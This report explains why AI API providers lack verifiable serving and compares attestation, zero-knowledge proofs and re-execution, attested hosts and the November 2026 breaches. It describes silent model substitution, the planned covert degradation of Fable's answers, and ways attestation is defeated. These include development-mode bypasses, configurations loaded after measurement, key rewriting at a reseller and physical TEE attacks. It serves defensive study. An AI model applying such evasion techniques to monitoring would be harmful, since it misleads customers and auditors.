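# Why AI API providers have not offered verifiable serving

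## What verifiable serving is and how it works

Most organisations that build on large AI models use a provider, a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API). With verifiable serving, each response comes with evidence that lets the customer or an outside auditor check which model and configuration produced it. The large providers of closed models do not offer this as a standard feature. People who have looked at the problem blame the computation it requires, a conflict with the ways providers save money, the secrecy of models and code, or a lack of demand.

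Suppose a customer pays for Llama 70B, a model developed by Meta, which has published its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The seventy billion weights fill about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Reducing the number of bits, known as quantization, lets the provider use fewer chips but changes the answers slightly. The provider could also answer with a smaller model of the same family, or an older version. The text would read fluently in every case, and a customer who asked for a summary of an insurance claim would have no other summary to compare it with.

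Customers of closed models, whose weights stay secret, are worse off. They cannot even tell whether the same model answers each time, as Tinfoil, a company that hosts models on attested hardware, points out in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (2026).

### The path of a request

The serving stack is the software and hardware that turn a customer's request into a model's response. At nearly every stage, the provider has a choice that the customer cannot see.

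The request may first reach a router, which decides which model, version or machine will answer. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), a draft internet standard, warns that a router can send the request to a cheaper model while the customer is billed for the expensive one. Safety classifiers, small models that look for dangerous requests, may then delay the request, block it or send it elsewhere. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, sends requests that look like cyberattacks to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. The customer knows about this switch because OpenAI chose to report it, through a notice to the user and the model field in the response logs.

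Next the stack assembles the prompt that the model will read. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signed API receipts, describes how software along the way can add default settings, insert policy instructions or rewrite the customer's words. The software can also cut a long document to fit a shorter context window. The model may not run at all if the provider has a stored answer to a similar request. *NANOZK*, a proposal for cryptographic proofs of model output, includes such cached replies among the substitutions that users cannot detect.

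If the model does run, the provider chooses the weights and their precision. *VeriLLM* (2025) also lists less obvious ways to cut costs: pruning, which deletes weights; distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the larger one; and compression of the KV cache, which holds the stored results of processing the text so far. At each step, the model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and sampling software draws one token from the list. A filter may then remove or rewrite part of the finished text before the provider's software adds the model's name to the response.

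Many of these choices are sensible, and some protect the public, but they mean that customers can infer less from a model's name than it seems. In the system card for its Claude Fable model, published on June 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier would look for work on frontier AI development and that the service would then silently degrade the answers. The methods included changing the prompt, directly steering the model's internal activity and adding small sets of weights. After a public outcry, Anthropic switched to visibly routing such requests to another model, Opus 4.8. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* concludes from this case that a provider could apply the same techniques to one demographic group, or one person, without disclosing it, and that outsiders would find it very hard to know.

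### The claim to prove

The claim at issue is that response *y* came from weights *W* under configuration *C* on input *x*. Because a language model produces one token at a time, the claim is really a chain of smaller ones. For every position *i* in the response,

*y*ᵢ = Sample( *M*(*W*, *C*, *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁), *s*ᵢ )

where *M* is the model's computation, which yields the probabilities, and *s*ᵢ is the random number that the sampling software used to pick a token. The random numbers matter more than one might expect. Nearly any text has some small probability under nearly any model, so without them a checker can say only that *y* is a likely or unlikely product of *W*.

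*C* must also include everything else that shapes the output: numerical precision, sampling settings, and any hidden system prompt or filter. Grace Kind divides the guarantee similarly in a blog post. The input, settings and model must be the ones the customer sent or requested, and the output must reach the customer unchanged. A proof that covered the weights but not the prompt would have missed part of what Anthropic planned for Fable.

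Because *W* can take up hundreds of gigabytes, people usually refer to it by a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if a single weight changes. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the published files and compute the fingerprint. With a closed model, the provider publishes the fingerprint, and customers can't tell whether it belongs to the flagship model or a cheaper one unless someone who has seen the weights confirms it. Even without that confirmation, the fingerprint can show that the model being served today is the same one served last month, or the one an independent evaluator examined.

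People easily confuse this claim with three others. One is that the prompt stayed private. Neither property guarantees the other, since a provider can run the wrong model in sealed hardware that hides the prompt from its own staff, or prove which model ran while reading every prompt. Some methods can serve both purposes. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adapts methods for hiding prompts to check which model ran, though its guarantees differ from those of a full cryptographic proof. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, set out to provide both properties with a protocol designed for that purpose.

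A faithfully computed answer can still be false, so verifiable serving does not guarantee that an answer is true. Cryptographers add to the confusion by calling inference "correct" when the machine carried out the computation faithfully.

The last is that the model behaves as it did when someone tested it. Verifiable serving helps with this because it can show that *W* and *C* match what the testers used, but it cannot show that the tests covered the kind of request the customer is now making.

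### Attestation

The first of the three technical routes relies on special hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a machine whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Attestation is a signed statement from that hardware about what it has loaded. In a typical design it works like this:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. That software then hashes the weights. Together the hashes form the measurement.
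2. The customer's software sends a fresh random number, so that the provider cannot replay an old statement.
3. The chip signs the measurement, the random number and an encryption key that exists only inside the TEE. It signs with a secret key rooted in the manufacturer's own certificates.
4. The customer's software checks the signature, then compares the measurement with a reference value. For open code and open weights, an outsider can work out that value independently.
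5. If everything matches, the customer's software encrypts the request so that only the TEE can open it.

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the evidence has to cover those as well as the central processor. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype, combines evidence from both on Intel and NVIDIA hardware and adds software logs that the operator cannot edit without detection. Attestation can also protect the model's owner. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the owner releases the key to encrypted weights only after the TEE passes attestation.

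The customer no longer has to take the provider's word for what is running, but must trust the chip makers and trust that nobody has broken the hardware or stolen its keys. Someone also has to read the code, because an attestation states what the machine loaded and doesn't check the arithmetic behind a particular answer. If the approved software can forward some requests to another machine, the signature stays valid even when the other machine answers. If the measurement covers the software but not the weights, the provider can load any model into the TEE. The customer then gets only private inference, which provides good evidence about who can read the prompt but none about which model replied.

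### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It lets a provider prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing anything about the secret inputs, which here are the model's weights.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to *W*, a value that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them.
2. It translates the model's computation into a very large system of equations, which hold together only if every step is right.
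3. It runs the model on *x* and keeps the intermediate results.
4. From these it generates a proof that it knows weights which match the commitment and turn *x* into *y*.
5. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment, *x* and *y*. It never sees the weights.

Transformers, the design behind most language models, process text in a stack of layers. *NANOZK* makes the fourth step more manageable by producing a separate proof of constant size for each layer. The proofs must be linked to show that each layer's output is the next layer's input. Otherwise, a provider could submit valid proofs for layers that were not part of the same computation.

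Cryptographic proof requires the least trust in people of the three routes. The customer relies on the cryptography and the software that implements it, though some proof systems also need a one-time setup that someone must carry out honestly. The proof still doesn't link the model to a product name, so a provider can commit to a small model, sell it under the name of a large one, and generate valid proofs. The proof also doesn't cover a system prompt or output filter that sits outside its equations.

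The method has stayed out of ordinary use because it is too slow. Earlier systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

### Re-execution

The remaining approach, and the most familiar, is to run the computation again. The provider records the input, the response, the settings and the random numbers. It should commit to this record immediately so that it cannot alter it later. A checker with the same weights then picks a response and feeds the prompt and response through the model in one pass to get the probabilities at each position. This is faster than generating the response because the checker already has every token. The checker then tests whether those probabilities and the recorded random numbers should have produced the recorded tokens. The comparison needs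 some tolerance, because identical weights on different chips can give slightly different numbers.

An auditor can detect model swaps without checking every response. Suppose a provider swaps the model in 5 percent of its responses, and an auditor picks 100 responses at random and recognises every swap among them. The chance that the auditor finds no swaps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The calculation fails if the provider can guess in advance which responses the auditor will pick, because it can then use the correct model for those. CommitLLM, a protocol for open-weight models from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and LambdaClass, has the provider make commitments that can be audited later, and lets it keep serving on ordinary GPUs.

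A customer with an open-weight model and enough hardware can do the checking without trusting anyone else, but a customer with that much hardware has little need for the API. Everyone else must trust whoever does the checking. For a closed model, the checker is either the provider, whom the customer would then still have to trust, or an auditor to whom the provider has given access to its weights.

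### What an ordinary API response shows

Providers send some information about how they served a request. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference for one of its main API endpoints as of October 2026, the response includes the model's name and a service tier, which may differ from the tier the customer requested. The response also includes system_fingerprint, a label for the backend configuration, but OpenAI has deprecated both this field and the seed setting, which made a "best effort" at repeatable output without guaranteeing it.

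xAI still documents a label of the same kind in xAI's *Fingerprint*. Despite the name, it is not a hash that a customer can recompute from the weights. A changed value shows that the provider reported a different configuration, as the developer Vincent Schmalbach notes, and gives no clue to what changed. An unchanged value shows only that the provider reported the same one.

Anthropic makes a firmer promise. Its *Model IDs and versioning* page states that each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights and that an updated model gets a new ID. But the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under the same ID, and the page says customers may notice small differences when they do. The promise therefore covers *W* but only some of *C*, and a customer cannot use the ID to test whether it is kept.

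Token probabilities are the most informative data that providers offer. For some models, OpenAI returns up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, with the logarithm of each one's probability. In OpenAI's example of a greeting, the values for the first token convert to about 73 percent for "Hello" and 27 percent for "Hi". A customer with a trusted copy of the model could compare a few hundred of these values and would probably notice a substitution, but no trusted copy of a closed model exists outside the provider's control. The probabilities also come from the same machines as the text, and a dishonest provider could alter them or serve the genuine model whenever a request looks like a test.

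A watermark does not prove which model produced a response. Claude models embed an imperceptible watermark in their text to identify it as AI-generated, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, but several models can share the same watermark.

Signatures from providers would help somewhat. Flores proposes a signature that binds the model's name to the exact bytes of the response, and Guan proposes signed receipts that link each response to its request. Both would expose tampering on the way to the customer. However, Flores notes that a provider can produce a valid signature on a false model name, and Guan says a receipt does not prove which exact weights were used or that there were no hidden prompts. The customer would have a record that the provider could not later disown, which could be valuable in a lawsuit, but that record would not reveal whether the provider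 had done anything wrong.

### The position in December 2026

The closest a large closed-model provider has come to verifiable serving is a privacy product. OpenAI announced on November 25, 2026 that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). It processes encrypted prompts in attested hardware so that OpenAI cannot read them. Anthropic has worked on similar designs with the security company Irregular, and their joint whitepaper says the aims are to protect model weights and user data. Attestation of a model would need the same technology, which these projects use for other purposes.

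Anthropic has publicly committed to going further, with a prototype of "provable inference" that would tie outputs to a specific set of weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* quotes this commitment. A few smaller hosts already attest the open-weight models they serve. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the startup Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs.

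None of this is available for ordinary API requests. OpenAI's documented response format has no field for an attestation or a proof, Anthropic's assurance about fixed weights is a sentence in its documentation, and xAI's fingerprint is a label that xAI assigns. Customers who call these models through the standard API still have to trust the provider about what produced the response.

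## Which attested services exist and what they prove

Customers can already buy attested answers, mostly from small companies that host open-weight models. Phala, NEAR AI, Tinfoil and Chutes run such models in TEEs and let customers check the attestations. Venice resells access to machines run by NEAR AI and Phala. OpenAI is testing a similar system for its closed models, and Apple, Google and Meta use the same approach for AI features in consumer products. Nearly all of these companies built their systems to keep prompts private. Tinfoil also ties each attestation to an exact set of weights, and says it has seen no other provider offer this.

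### Hosts of open-weight models

Phala and NEAR AI both build on dstack, open-source software for running containers (programs packaged with everything they need) inside a TEE. The model runs on an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs in Practice* explains that such a GPU has its own identity and secret keys on the chip. The GPU uses these to set up an encrypted session with the protected virtual machine on the CPU, so the host cannot read the data passing between them.

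An attestation from this stack covers the operating system and a configuration file that lists the containers and their settings. Customers rely mostly on the hash of that file, called the compose hash. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a procedure in which the customer's software checks the attestation of Phala's gateway. If the customer has listed the compose hashes it accepts, the software confirms that the running version is one of them. A customer who has listed none learns that the hardware is genuine, but may be talking to a version that nobody has reviewed.

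A public registry called *Is private inference real yet?* repeats checks of this kind every day. In a May 2026 snapshot, it tested whether each statement was fresh, whether the hardware's signature was valid, whether the encryption key belonged to the TEE, and whether the evidence covered the GPU and the compose hash. Its table had no column for the weights. A separate program that some NEAR AI customers use comes closest to checking the model, by comparing the name of the model being served with the name the customer requested. A name is weaker evidence than a hash, because someone could have changed the files stored under that name.

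A valid attestation can also describe an insecure machine. The registry found that every model Phala itself hosted on RedPill, its API service, ran on a development version of the operating system that let the operator log in remotely. The attestation accurately reflected this, because the hardware measured the script that installed the operator's key. The registry gave these models a "Stage 0" verdict and noted that customers could not fix this with any check of their own. It gave the same verdict to models that RedPill obtained from Chutes. Chutes documents a measured startup, remote attestation and a rule that admits only signed software images, but the evidence that reached the registry included neither a GPU attestation nor a compose hash, so outsiders could not match the running software to published code.

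### Closed models and consumer products

OpenAI announced Private Inference on September 29, 2026, as half of a business package called Private Intelligence. According to Faisal, it was still an alpha product with no general release date when the customer test began in November. The other half, Private Safety Processing, deals with misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while its safety systems for customers whose data it does not store judge each interaction separately. Axios's *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Private Safety Processing instead looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning.

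Anthropic has taken a different approach to serving the same customers. Axios reported in August that businesses had to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in September the company announced a system that keeps the stored data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys, and sends automated warnings directly to the customer.

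These companies compete on limiting who can read a customer's data. The abstract of *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI, also presents attestation as a way to guarantee how a provider accesses and processes data. The hardware could report a hash of the weights too, but OpenAI has announced Private Inference as protection for prompts and responses, so customers still have to trust OpenAI about which model is running.

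The *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, presents a design for protecting both the user's data and the owner's model. As in Red Hat's design, the attestation used to protect the model is meant for the company that owns the weights, and shows that company exactly what is about to run. The customer doesn't learn this unless someone passes on the evidence in a form the customer can check.

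*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes the private AI clouds that Apple, Google and Meta already run for the public. One reason it gives for building them is that a company that cannot read its users' chats has much less to hand over in a lawsuit. In a copyright lawsuit, for example, the New York Times obtained an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million user chats. The essay also warns that users must still trust the chip makers, the outside companies that run parts of the network, and the systems that monitor for abuse.

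Apple goes furthest in letting outsiders check what its servers run. It publishes the software for its Private Cloud Compute servers, and a user's device will not send a request to a server whose measurement is missing from a public log. But someone who asks a phone to summarise a message has not requested a particular model, so companies have little reason to prove to that person which one produced the summary.

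An audit of Meta's system shows that a measurement can miss files that change what the system runs. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high severity, in the TEEs that process WhatsApp messages for AI features (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*). In one case, the system loaded a configuration file after the hardware had taken its measurement, and the file could be used to insert other code. In another, the system relied on the firmware's own report of how up to date the firmware was. Trail of Bits was looking for ways to expose messages, but a configuration file loaded after the measurement could also specify a different model.

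| Service | What the attestation covers | Who can check it | Does it show which model answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Operating system, serving code, settings and a hash of the weights | The customer's software; anyone can recompute the hash of an open model | Yes, for open-weight models |
| NEAR AI | Operating system, GPU and container configuration | The customer's software, using public code | By name only |
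| Phala | Gateway software and container configuration | The customer's software, if the customer lists accepted versions | Only if the gateway properly checks the machine behind it |
| Venice | The NEAR AI or Phala machine behind it | The customer's software | No better than that machine's own attestation |
| Chutes | Startup process and signed software images | In May 2026, outsiders had little to compare | No |
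| OpenAI's Private Inference | An isolated environment for customer data | Businesses in the test | OpenAI announced it as a privacy feature |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design | The software that handles prompts and weights | The owners of the data and of the model | It is a design, not a service |
| Apple, Google and Meta | Serving software | At Apple, the user's device and outside researchers | Users choose a feature, not a model |

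### Adding the weights to the attestation

Tinfoil's February 2026 post, discussed on Hacker News as *How an inference provider can prove they're not serving a quantized model*, explains how a service that keeps prompts private can also prove which model it runs. Ordinary attestation does not cover the weights, because the hardware measures the machine when it starts and the weights are loaded from disk afterwards.

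Tinfoil's tool, Modelwrap, makes the startup measurement cover data that the machine has not yet loaded:

1. Tinfoil downloads one fixed version of a model from Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish weights, and packs the files into a read-only disk image.
2. The tool splits the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in groups, and repeats this until a single root hash of 32 bytes remains.
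3. Tinfoil puts the root hash into the startup instructions of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The hardware measures those instructions, so the attestation includes the root hash.
4. Whenever the serving software reads a block of the weights, the kernel hashes the block and checks it against the root. If the two do not match, the read fails.

This arrangement is called a Merkle tree, and it is cheap even for very large models. A model of 140 gigabytes has about 34 million blocks. Each group contains 128 hashes, so four levels of grouping are enough (128⁴ is about 268 million). Since a hash takes up 32 bytes and a block 4,096, the first level of hashes adds 1/128 to the size of the image. All the levels together add

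1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127

or about 0.8 percent, which is what Tinfoil measured. Preparing Kimi K2, a model of 554 gigabytes, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and it has to be done only once. The checks slow down the loading of a model and have no effect on its answers afterwards.

Modelwrap uses a kernel feature that Android phones have used since 2013 to detect changes to their system software. Tinfoil considered a simpler method, in which the machine checks the developer's signature on the model files after downloading them, but rejected it because whoever controls the host could alter the disk after the check. Modelwrap avoids this problem because the kernel checks the data on every read.

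For an open-weight model, anyone can run the tool on the published files and compare the root hash with the one in the attestation. A company with private weights can build the image itself and encrypt it so that even Tinfoil cannot read it. Its customers can then tell only whether the model has changed, and a closed-model provider could offer the same assurance.

The hash of the weight files alone does not show whether the model is quantized when it runs. Serving software can read 16-bit weights from disk and convert them to 8 bits in memory, or keep the weights intact and store the KV cache at lower precision. The files would match the hash in both cases. To rule this out, the attestation has to cover the software's startup settings, and someone has to know what each setting does. Tinfoil attests these settings, so a careful customer can check for quantization.

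One reader in the Hacker News discussion was more convinced by running the same tests on every provider and comparing the scores, a method that Tinfoil's post mentions only in passing. Test scores reflect all the settings at once, including ones that nobody thought to measure, but they are less precise than a hash, which reveals a single changed bit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a paper on detecting model substitution, points out that programs trained to recognise a model from its output may miss subtle swaps within one family of models. Tests and hashes catch different things, so a customer who had both would be hard to deceive.

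A service built for privacy would need several additions to prove which model it runs. Its attested measurement would have to include a hash of the weights and the settings that affect precision, and someone would have to publish the correct hash for each model name. The software would also have to be unable to load new weights after startup, because disk checks don't cover weights that arrive over the network. Finally, each answer would have to be signed by the attested machine or sent over an encrypted connection that ends inside it. Otherwise, the customer would have proof about a machine that might not have written the answer.

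### Gateways and resellers

That last requirement is hard to meet when a request passes through several machines. NEAR AI's customers reach its models through a gateway, which picks a machine to run each request. According to the registry, NEAR AI changed the gateway in March and April 2026 to verify the attestation of each machine before sending it requests. However, the company had not filled in the list of compose hashes that the gateway should accept, so any genuine, up-to-date Intel TEE would pass, whatever software it was running.

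A program on the customer's side can check whether an attested service is using the model the customer requested. For example, hermes-agent keeps its own registry of approved configurations for each model and compares the name of the model being served with the name requested. On May 5, 2026, this comparison detected that a live service was using Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in response to a request for DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from a different developer. The registry doesn't record the reason for the switch. The provider might have redirected a retired model's name to a newer model, or it might have been cutting costs, and customers could not tell which from outside. Without the name check, they would not have known about the switch at all, even though the service was attested.

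Resellers put another server between the user and the TEE. Venice passes encrypted prompts to TEEs at NEAR AI or Phala, and its own server is supposed to be unable to read them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw in this design that a researcher known as KTibow reported in November. The key that the TEE uses to encrypt its answer travels in an unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. An insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could insert a different key and read the answers. They could presumably also replace the answers with text from another model, unless the TEE signs what it sends. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw.

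Customers of services without attestation cannot trace where their requests go. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos looked for leaks by sending about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique web link and fake credentials, and watching for anyone who used them. The study also produced evidence about who was processing the requests. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that one router quietly forwarded part of its traffic to a marketplace where individuals sell access to models. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify, as well as a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. The router's customers could not tell which machine or model had produced a given answer.

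### The incidents of November 2026

The Dragos study found that attackers had been copying prompts at three or more hosts. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many hosts, announced on November 22 that it had removed three of them. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that it removed 125 endpoints from its list of endpoints that do not retain data, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter had not named the three hosts by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller, relying on a post on X, says that Phala was apparently one of them. Phala has published its own reports of a November incident, and OpenRouter links to one.

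Phala runs private inference only in TEEs, so its hardware should have stopped an intruder from reading prompts. Miller says the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and that the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. The protection was switched off, so the hardware itself did not fail. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar cases in which customers' traffic passed through Phala software left in a development mode. The episode hurt Phala's business, since OpenRouter had supplied most of its traffic and, by Miller's account, sent none after November 11.

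Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes an earlier incident that year. In June, Phala found that a flaw in its cloud API had let an attacker change some customers' protected machines and add a malicious script that ran before their software started. The script may have read secrets that the machine had decrypted. dstack includes such scripts in the measured configuration, so a customer who compared the compose hash with an approved value should have been able to detect the change. This comparison protects secrets only if the customer's software makes it before releasing them.

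The NEAR AI breach is more troubling because the protection was on. The attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program NEAR AI used to run its models inside the TEE. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that on November 8 the attacker could have seen requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them. The attacker also downloaded the account details of about 100 users and retrieved data from 18 AI agents on an older system outside the TEEs. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had accessed its Private Chat product's stored conversations or uploaded files.

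According to the company, confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host machine, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the protected environment. During the attack, the attestation would still have been accurate, but only in showing that the machine had started with the published code, which contained the flaw.

The details matter even more for model identity than for privacy. According to Miller, the weakness lay in a control function that lets an administrator update the model's weights while the server is running. NEAR AI had not set the password protecting it, and a second bug, in the company's own proxy, let an outside request reach it. NEAR AI's report describes no tampering with models. Still, an attested server with a working function for replacing its weights cannot prove which weights it is using, even if it checked every block when it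 loaded them. Either the operator or an intruder could have replaced them since.

Public code did give outsiders a chance to prevent the attack. Teemoon, a small company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had been reviewing each new version of the software. It noted in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy protected them from outside requests. But it missed both the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy. Miller counts one professional audit of the software beneath these services, a 2025 examination of dstack by the firm zkSecurity, and knows of no private inference provider with a programme that pays people to report flaws in it. Volunteers have done most of the checking. When a provider publishes its code so that "anyone" can verify it, the assurance this gives depends roughly on how much effort people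 put into reading it.

### Who holds the machine

A TEE has to withstand a much better-placed opponent when it is used to prove model identity than when it is used to protect privacy. Privacy products are designed mainly to protect against outsiders and the provider's own staff. The provider itself generally wants them to work, since a leak would embarrass it and a system it cannot read protects it from court orders. With model identity, the provider is the suspect. It chooses the hardware, may keep it in its own building, and saves money on every request it answers with a cheaper model.

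*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that researchers published physical attacks in 2025 that can defeat TEE protections on hardware from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist attacks that require physical access to the machine. That answer is reasonable for a bank that rents a server in a guarded data centre and worries about hackers, but much less reassuring for a customer who wants to check the company that owns the server, since that company has physical access.

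Phala (2025) told its customers that they were fully protected and did not need to act, because an attacker would need direct access to a running server. In the same statement, Phala conceded that attestation alone does not prove where a machine is. The signature comes from a genuine chip, but that chip could be in a locked facility or on somebody's desk.

One remedy is to keep the provider away from the hardware. If the provider rents its machines from a large cloud company, it can't open them up, and the customer needs to worry only that the two might collude. But the customer needs evidence that the chip is in that company's data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestations carried no real endorsement from Google as the operator. Developers have since built Proof of Cloud, a separate scheme in which witnesses vouch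 that a machine belongs to a cloud company. The customer then has to trust the witnesses and the cloud company instead of the provider, but neither profits directly from a swapped model.

The remaining risk may be acceptable for most commercial purposes. To cheat an attested customer, a provider would have to commit deliberate fraud, either by breaking the security of its own hardware or by hiding something in code that outsiders can read. On an ordinary API, it would only have to change a setting. A government that relied on attestation to confirm which model a rival was running would have reason to demand stronger assurance, because the rival would have the money and motive for a physical attack.

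### Open weights, few attestations

Attested serving is easiest for hosts of open-weight models. The weights are already public, so publishing a hash of them reveals nothing secret. Modelwrap and dstack are both open source. Google Cloud rents machines whose CPU and GPU both produce attestations, so a host does not need to buy its own hardware.

Few hosts offer attested serving. Miller estimates that TEE hosts together handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, and most of them attest their software but not the model weights. Some of the other hosts may have private serving code they don't want inspected, and attestation limits how freely a host can change its setup, but the secrecy of the weights cannot be what stops them.

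## The computing cost of attestation and proof

On hardware that supports attestation, a busy server loses a few percent of its output to it, so the worry about computation, usually the first obstacle people name, seems exaggerated for attestation. Zero-knowledge proofs require far more computation if the provider has to prove every response. The fastest systems of 2026 spend roughly 40 to 95 times as much GPU time on a proof as on the inference itself. Proving only a small random sample of responses, however, could take less computation than attesting all of them.

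### What attestation costs

A TEE slows a server down mainly when data moves between the processor and the GPU. The processor encrypts each request before passing it to the GPU, the GPU decrypts it, and the output goes back the same way. Once the weights and the request are in the GPU's memory, the arithmetic runs about as fast as it would on an unprotected machine. Start-up also takes longer, because the hardware has to measure the software and the weights have to cross the encrypted link, but this delay matters little if the server then runs for weeks.

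*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* measures the speed of serving Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, with and without the TEE. The benchmark used one H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.23% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.18% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.38% |
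| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.88% |

The TEE seems to reduce throughput by adding a nearly fixed delay to each step the model takes. With a single request, each step produces one token, so a drop from 117 to 99 tokens per second means that a step takes 10.1 milliseconds instead of 8.5. When 64 requests are processed together, a step takes about 68 milliseconds with the TEE and 66 without it. The added delay is between 1.5 and 2 milliseconds in both cases, but with 64 requests it is spread over 64 tokens.

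The 2.88 percent overhead matters most to providers because they charge by the token and serve many customers at once. They would have to buy about 3 percent more GPUs to handle the same traffic. On a busy server, the first token arrives 11 milliseconds later, a delay no reader would notice.

Flagship models are a harder case because a model with hundreds of billions of weights usually needs several GPUs, and an attested service must also protect the partial results they exchange at every layer. The performance loss may stay below 10 percent if the hardware can encrypt this traffic at full speed, but it could be much larger if the data has to pass through the CPU. A benchmark on one GPU doesn't measure this loss because it involves no traffic between GPUs.

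### Which chips can attest

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* names NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations as GPUs with TEE support. Miller lists Intel, AMD and NVIDIA as makers of the chips used for private inference. Song (2026) mentions in passing in *FlashProve-Next*, a paper on another subject, that attestation does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium AI chips. That may be too broad in Google's case, since Google already runs an attested cloud for its own consumer features.

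If only some of a provider's chips support attestation, a model served across all of them can have only part of its traffic attested. The provider has to reserve a pool of suitable machines for attested requests. That pool is partly idle when demand is low, and when demand is high, its excess requests can't move to the general machines. Suppose the provider keeps its general machines 80 percent busy and the attested pool only 60 percent busy. Each attested token then uses a third more hardware, which is more than ten times the loss from the TEE itself. A lightly used pool also handles fewer requests at once, and the benchmark's throughput loss under those conditions was closer to 15 percent than to 3.

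A provider that attested all its traffic on suitable chips would avoid this problem. For a provider that has ordered many other chips, a shortage of suitable ones could easily cost more than encryption.

### Why a proof costs more than the answer

GPUs run language models quickly because they multiply low-precision numbers in dedicated circuits and discard most intermediate results. A prover has to keep or recompute those results, encode them with an error-correcting code, hash them, and show that each follows from the ones before. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), an open-source proof system, commits to 117 billion numbers to prove the computation for one 4,096-token sequence in Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion weights.

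Matrix multiplication makes up most of ordinary inference but takes comparatively little computation to prove. A technique called sumcheck lets the prover reduce a claim about billions of products to a claim about one random point, where a false claim almost certainly fails. The steps between the multiplications, such as rounding a number or turning scores into probabilities, are much harder to express as equations, so the prover looks up each result in a table and proves that the lookup is correct. Sable makes about 108 billion lookups for the 4,096 tokens, or 26 million per token.

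The equations also need whole numbers. GPUs normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result can change with the order of the additions. Current systems mostly replace the model with an integer version that has one right answer at every step.

Proof systems do arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock wraps around at twelve. Sable's prime is about 2³¹, and a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can already reach 2²⁹. If a total could exceed the prime, a dishonest provider could change it by exactly the value of the prime and the equations would still hold. The prover therefore has to show that every quantity stays within bounds. zkLLM, a system from 2024, avoided the problem by using a much larger prime, but each operation on larger numbers takes longer.

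Memory is also a constraint. A sequence of 16,384 tokens produces about 600 billion intermediate values, too many to fit in the memory of the GPU or its host machine, so Sable works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes what it cannot store.

### FlashProve step by step

Anthropic had committed to building a prototype of provable inference, and *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) introduced one called FlashProve. Anthropic's security research group, the Frontier Red Team, built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights.

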